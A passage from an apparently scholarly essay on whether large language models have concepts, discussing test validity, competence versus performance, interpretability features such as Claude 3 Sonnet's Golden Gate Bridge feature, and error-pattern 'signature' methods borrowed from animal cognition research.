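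Butlin's argument never required a system to see skin, so images make less difference to it than one might expect. They do change what success depends on, because a model trained to answer questions about photographs has to fit its answers to what is in them. Such a model may still represent a thing in a picture separately from the same thing named in text. *Line of Sight* (2025) found that a model's representations of images and text were largely separate but became increasingly shared in its deeper layers.

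*A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models* (2025) makes a broader objection, that language models work entirely inside a "quoted environment". They learn patterns in what people have written about Paris and have no link to the city itself. Someone who has been there can drop the quotation marks, so to speak, and think about the place. Agents are a problem for this view. When an agent runs a program and it crashes, the error message arrives as text, and a programmer once chose its wording, but it appears at that moment because of the state of the machine. The objection keeps more of its force for Paris, which few agents can check on. (Most people who think about Antarctica have never been there either.)

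What is true of rashes and what people write about rashes are nearly coextensive, in Allen and Hauser's terms, so most tests can't separate them. An agent can be tested on a case where the truth and the writing differ. Suppose a command is documented as returning a sorted list, but the installed version returns an unsorted one. An agent that runs the command, finds the discrepancy and plans around the real behaviour is not just following what people wrote. This test would be the counterpart of putting oleic acid on a live ant.

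### Whether one success predicts the next

We trust a half-hour driving test because people who can park and turn in traffic can usually do the other things driving requires. Psychologists say a test has construct validity if it measures the general ability it is meant to measure. A test that has construct validity for people may not have it for language models.

ConceptARC is a set of coloured-grid puzzles, each based on a simple concept. Mitchell's group asked three models and a group of people to state the rule for each puzzle as well as produce the grid. When people got the grid right, they stated the intended rule about 90 per cent of the time, compared with about 70 per cent for the models. In a puzzle about horizontal and vertical shapes, OpenAI's o3 stated a wrong rule that happened to give the right grid. A Gemini model found a rule that fitted the examples but gave the wrong grid.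 The rule relied on the numbers that stood for colours in the text version, such as 8 for cyan, so people who saw the colours could not have thought of it.

A model that passes a test can also fail when the task changes slightly. GPT-3 matched or beat people on most of a set of analogy tests, which included questions such as how *pqrs* should change if *abc* changes to *abd*. Martha Lewis and Mitchell then shuffled the alphabet or replaced its letters with symbols. People did about as well as before, but GPT-3 and its successors did much worse. Keller and Eisenmann (2026), in *Understanding Large Language Models*, describe a similar result with a test of whether a child understands false beliefs. GPT-3.5 correctly answered that someone who finds a bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate" and reads the label will expect chocolate. When Tomer Ullman made the bag transparent, the model often failed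 to recognise that the person could see the popcorn.

All of these models are out of date, so their scores are weak evidence of what current ones can do. There is still good reason for caution. We generalise from one task to another in people because we know a lot about which of their abilities go together, and we know much less about this in models. The potemkin study and PotARCin found that models that could define a concept or infer a rule often failed to use it in other ways. If a concept is something usable in more than one task, this makes a pass weaker evidence that a model has the concept.

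### Failing a test without lacking the ability

*Bringing Comparative Cognition To Computers* (2025) calls for experiments that neither overstate nor understate what AI systems can do. Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, point out that researchers are quick to ask whether a model's success shows real competence, but seldom ask whether its failure shows a lack of it. They define competence as the capacity to meet a standard under ideal conditions. An animal looking in a mirror may fail to touch a mark on its face because it doesn't mind the mark, and a student who fails at mental arithmetic may succeed with pen and paper.

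Some failures come from demands unrelated to the ability under test. Hu and Frank tested models on whether "every child has studied" is better English than "every child have studied". They asked the models which sentence was better, and they also compared the probabilities the models assigned to the two. Models often did better by the second method, because a model can assign a higher probability to the grammatical sentence without being able to answer questions about grammar.

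Comparisons between language models and people can be unfair when only the people are prepared for the test. Lakretz and colleagues found that people beat models at matching verbs to their subjects in deeply nested sentences, but only the people had received instructions, practice and feedback. When Andrew Lampinen put a few examples in the prompt, models did as well as people or better.

A model may also need more computation than the test allows. Geiping and colleagues built an experimental model that can repeat its internal processing before it answers. One question described someone who tried to make lamps by putting glow sticks in jars, and had to get larger jars because the *blank* were too big. After a few repetitions the model favoured "jars", but after more repetitions, with no retraining or change to the question, it favoured the correct answer, "glow sticks".

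The third kind of failure is interference between two methods in the same network. Nanda and colleagues trained a small network on clock arithmetic, in which 9 + 5 makes 2 on a twelve-hour clock. The network had already formed a general method, but memorised answers still caused errors on new sums. Its scores improved once further training removed the memorised answers.

If researchers can blame any failure on the test, no failure will count against a model, just as a determined sceptic can find an associative explanation for anything a crow does. To avoid this, researchers can remove the suspected obstacle and see whether performance improves. In the dispute about altered alphabets, Webb and colleagues argued that the new version required counting letter positions, which models did badly without a tool such as a program for running code. If so, a model that could run code should do better,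 and continued failure would be evidence for Lewis and Mitchell.

Removing the obstacle can also give away the answer. Keller and Eisenmann report that when Pi and colleagues spelled out what follows from a bag being transparent, many of the models' errors disappeared. Pi and colleagues concluded that the models had lacked knowledge about the world, not the ability to represent beliefs. But knowing that people can see into a transparent bag, and so won't be fooled by its label, is arguably part of understanding belief. Hu and Frank's method is more convincing because comparing probabilities gives the model no hint.

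### Methods unlike ours

Millière and Rathkopf describe another bias, mechanistic chauvinism, which is the assumption that a model lacks real competence if it reaches its answers differently from people, however good the answers are. They judge competence by how general and flexible the method is. A network with a general method of addition can add, even if no person ever added that way, but one that has memorised a huge table of sums cannot, because the table is no help with a sum that isn't in it.

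Biologists judge wings in much the same way. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Methods in Comparative Cognition* notes that a bat's wing is made of extended fingers and an insect's is an outgrowth of its outer skeleton, yet both produce lift. Millière and Rathkopf accept people as the place to start, but deny that other thinkers must share every feature of human thinking. This is a possible reply to the objection that people are the right yardstick because human thought is the only clear case of thought in language and models learned from human text.

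What a pass shows depends partly on how we define a concept. Shea, replying to critics in *Symposium on Concepts at the Interface*, treats "concept" as a theoretical term that can have a more or less demanding definition. Human concepts draw on perception, movement, feelings and maps of space, and combine them in one picture of a situation. A definition that required all of this would exclude most current language models. A definition that required only general-purpose combination would admit many more candidates, but calling their representations concepts would then not imply that the candidates can reason as people do. The charge of chauvinism is therefore strongest against someone who accepts the less demanding definition but still rejects a model because it works differently.

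It also protects only general methods, and a score does not show whether the method is general. Looking inside the model helps determine that.

### The Golden Gate Bridge feature

In 2024 Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic examined the company's model Claude 3 Sonnet. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (Beckmann and Queloz, 2025) uses one of their results as its main example of something like a concept inside a model.

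At each step of processing, a network's internal state is a long list of numbers. Researchers train a second, simpler network, called a sparse autoencoder, to rebuild each state by adding a few patterns from a very large set. They call each pattern a feature, and a feature's activation is how much of it the state contains. Templeton and colleagues found millions of features and looked at what text and images activated them.

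One feature in a language model became active when the text mentioned the Golden Gate Bridge. It also became active for "the colored bridge in SF", for mentions of the bridge in other languages, and for photographs of it. A photograph of the bridge shares no words with a sentence about it, so resemblance between the inputs cannot explain why the feature responds to both.

The feature might have stood for bridges in general or for famous landmarks, so the researchers checked what activated it most strongly. Other bridges and other sights in San Francisco activated it to some degree, but the Golden Gate Bridge activated it most.

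Finally, they changed the feature's activation and checked whether the model's answers changed. Suppose a state had just two numbers, (2, 1), and the feature was the direction (0.6, 0.8). The feature's activation would be 2 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.8 = 2. If its highest normal activation were 5, raising it to ten times that, or 50, would mean adding 48 times the direction to the state, which gives (30.8, 39.4). Real states have thousands of numbers, but the operation is similar.

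When asked about its physical form, the unaltered model answered that it had none because it was an AI. With the feature at ten times its maximum, it answered "I am the Golden Gate Bridge" and described its orange colour and its cables. It kept bringing the conversation back to the bridge, whatever the subject.

The last step, changing the feature, matters because it shows that the model's answers depend on that feature. Finding the feature shows less, because any system that gets good at predicting text will develop internal states that correlate with what the text is about. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) adds that a match between internal states and something in the world does not show that the model represents it, since two networks can have similar internal arrangements without being sensitive to the same property.

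Turning a feature up to ten times its maximum is still a crude experiment, because it puts the network in a state that no ordinary text would produce. It shows that the feature can dominate the model's answers, but not what the feature contributes when someone asks about the bridge. Removing a feature and finding that one ability suffers would be better evidence. Millière and Buckner cite an experiment of this kind on grammar, in which erasing information about singular and plural from a model's internal states made it worse at matching verbs to subjects.

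Researchers have since found similar features elsewhere. *Visual Features Across Modalities* (Tarng, Goel and Kauvar) describes one that responds to eyes in prose in several languages, in faces made of typed characters, and in computer code that draws a face. Such features depend on the rest of the drawing, according to a passage from the paper quoted by Willison (2025). This is a good sign, because a colon represents an eye only in a typed face. *Circuit Tracing in Vision–Language Models* (Yang, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) traces connections between visual and verbal features and checks them by altering the features. *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues, 2026) reports internal representations of emotions in Claude Sonnet 4.5.

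Claude 3 Sonnet also had a feature for transport infrastructure, which responded to trains, ferries, tunnels and wormholes. These don't look much alike, but all are ways of getting somewhere. Allen and Hauser's untaught engine sorter could not have formed a category like that from the shapes of parts. But people write about tunnels and wormholes in similar terms, so the model could have picked up the grouping from their writing.

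These features are evidence against the simplest sceptical view, that a model has only separate habits for separate strings of words, but it is unclear how much more they show. *From Found to Designed* (2026) argues that the features found so far "fall far short of human concepts", which have an internal structure, belong to hierarchies and combine in new ways. A feature for the bridge could be part of a concept of the bridge without being usable in all the thoughts that the concept makes possible.

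### Whether a feature can be mistaken

The altered model's false claim to be a bridge is a poor example of a mistaken concept, because the experimenters had forced the feature on. A better test would be a photograph of the 25 de Abril Bridge in Lisbon, a red suspension bridge that resembles the one in San Francisco. If the photograph strongly activated the feature, that could be an error, or the feature could just be one for red suspension bridges.

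Beckmann and Queloz describe two ways to defend the first answer. Some philosophers think it is enough that other people can judge a use of the concept right or wrong, and people constantly judge models. Others appeal to function. If the feature's function is to represent the Golden Gate Bridge, its response to Lisbon is an error, much as a heart that pumps badly is malfunctioning. Dimitri Coelho Mollo and Raphaël Millière argue that training can supply such functions, because it keeps the internal states that help the model succeed and changes those that don't.

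Butlin's argument is an objection to the appeal to function. When training rewards predicting text, it keeps a feature because the feature helps predict what people wrote. If people often captioned photographs of Lisbon "Golden Gate Bridge", responding to Lisbon would help with prediction, so the feature would be performing its function. It would be making a mistake about the bridge only if training had rewarded identifying the bridge correctly. For a famous landmark, predicting what people wrote and identifying the landmark correctly rarely require different responses, which is a reason to look at cases where they do.

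Even if the feature can be wrong, that is an easy requirement to meet. On the same account, the harvester ant's response is also wrong when the ant carries off a live nestmate, yet Glock and Allen both require more than that to credit an animal with a concept.

Researchers could look for signs of error detection inside a model. They could show it the photograph from Lisbon, let the feature for the San Francisco bridge become active, and then add that a tram to Belém passes nearby. If a feature for the Lisbon bridge replaced that feature and the model withdrew what it had said about San Francisco, that would look much like correcting a classification. Researchers would then have to check that the first feature had not faded merely because the mention of Belém changed the topic, as might happen in any conversation.

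### Comparing errors instead of scores

One behaviour can have many causes, so success alone seldom identifies the cause. In *The signature-testing approach to mapping biological and artificial intelligences*, Taylor, Bastos and colleagues (2022) propose that researchers pay more attention to "signatures", the patterns of errors, biases and limits that a way of processing information produces. Colin Allen, who proposed the conditions on error detection, co-wrote the paper.

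When the pigeons called two different icons "same", the mistake revealed more about how they sorted the displays than their high scores did. Howard and Barron argue more generally in *Understanding the limits to animal cognition* that finding what an animal can't do is as important as finding what it can.

*Unlimited Associative Learning as a Null Hypothesis* argues that a powerful enough form of associative learning can explain success on the standard tests of causal reasoning, and that more experiments designed to exclude it are not the solution. Learning from trillions of words is so powerful that someone could likewise attribute almost any right answer from a language model to it, so researchers have to rely more on the model's mistakes as evidence.

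Mitchell describes a study in which GPT-4 made more mistakes when the right answer was an improbable piece of text, even if the task was otherwise equivalent. This pattern is a known sign of learning from text. A person's concept of a tree should not become less reliable because the correct sentence about a tree is unusual. If a newer model's errors still depended on how rare the wording was rather than how difficult the case was, that would count against its having a concept, even if it scored 95 per cent.

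Errors can also show whether two successes have a common source. Suppose a model sorts 100 doubtful plants, such as bonsai, bamboo and banana, into trees and non-trees, once from written descriptions and once from photographs, and gets 80 right each time. If the two sets of mistakes were unrelated, about 100 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 4 plants would appear in both. An overlap of 15 would suggest that the model uses the same boundary between trees and non-trees in both tests, though the experimenters would have to allow for some plants being harder to classify in any form. They could then alter the model's feature for trees and check whether the boundary shifted in the same way in both tests.

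Testing whether the model makes the same mistakes as people would be less useful, because it may have copied those mistakes from its training text, whereas a crow that shares a human bias cannot have copied it from our books. The most telling similarities would be in behavior that people show but rarely write down, such as which of two plants they take longer to classify.

Experiments that use as few words as possible would help. *CheeseBench* (2026) gives language models tasks based on published rodent experiments. The models get no instructions and have only a reward signal to learn from. A model might still recognise a famous maze from its training. If it did not, researchers could compare how its errors and a rat's change from trial to trial, because a rat that learns the layout of a maze makes different mistakes from one that learns a series of turns.

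A model's signatures may match neither a rat's nor a person's. The abstract of *How would we know if a machine "has concepts"?* (2026) describes current models' successes and failures as unlike those of any natural intelligence, and suggests that the differences may reveal something essential to what we mean by "concept". If Millière and Rathkopf are right, an unfamiliar pattern of errors is not a reason to deny that a model has concepts. Suppose a model misclassified bamboo for reasons no botanist would recognise, but did so consistently in words, in pictures and in its plans for a garden. It would have a better claim to a concept of trees than a model whose mistakes were humanlike but changed with every task.
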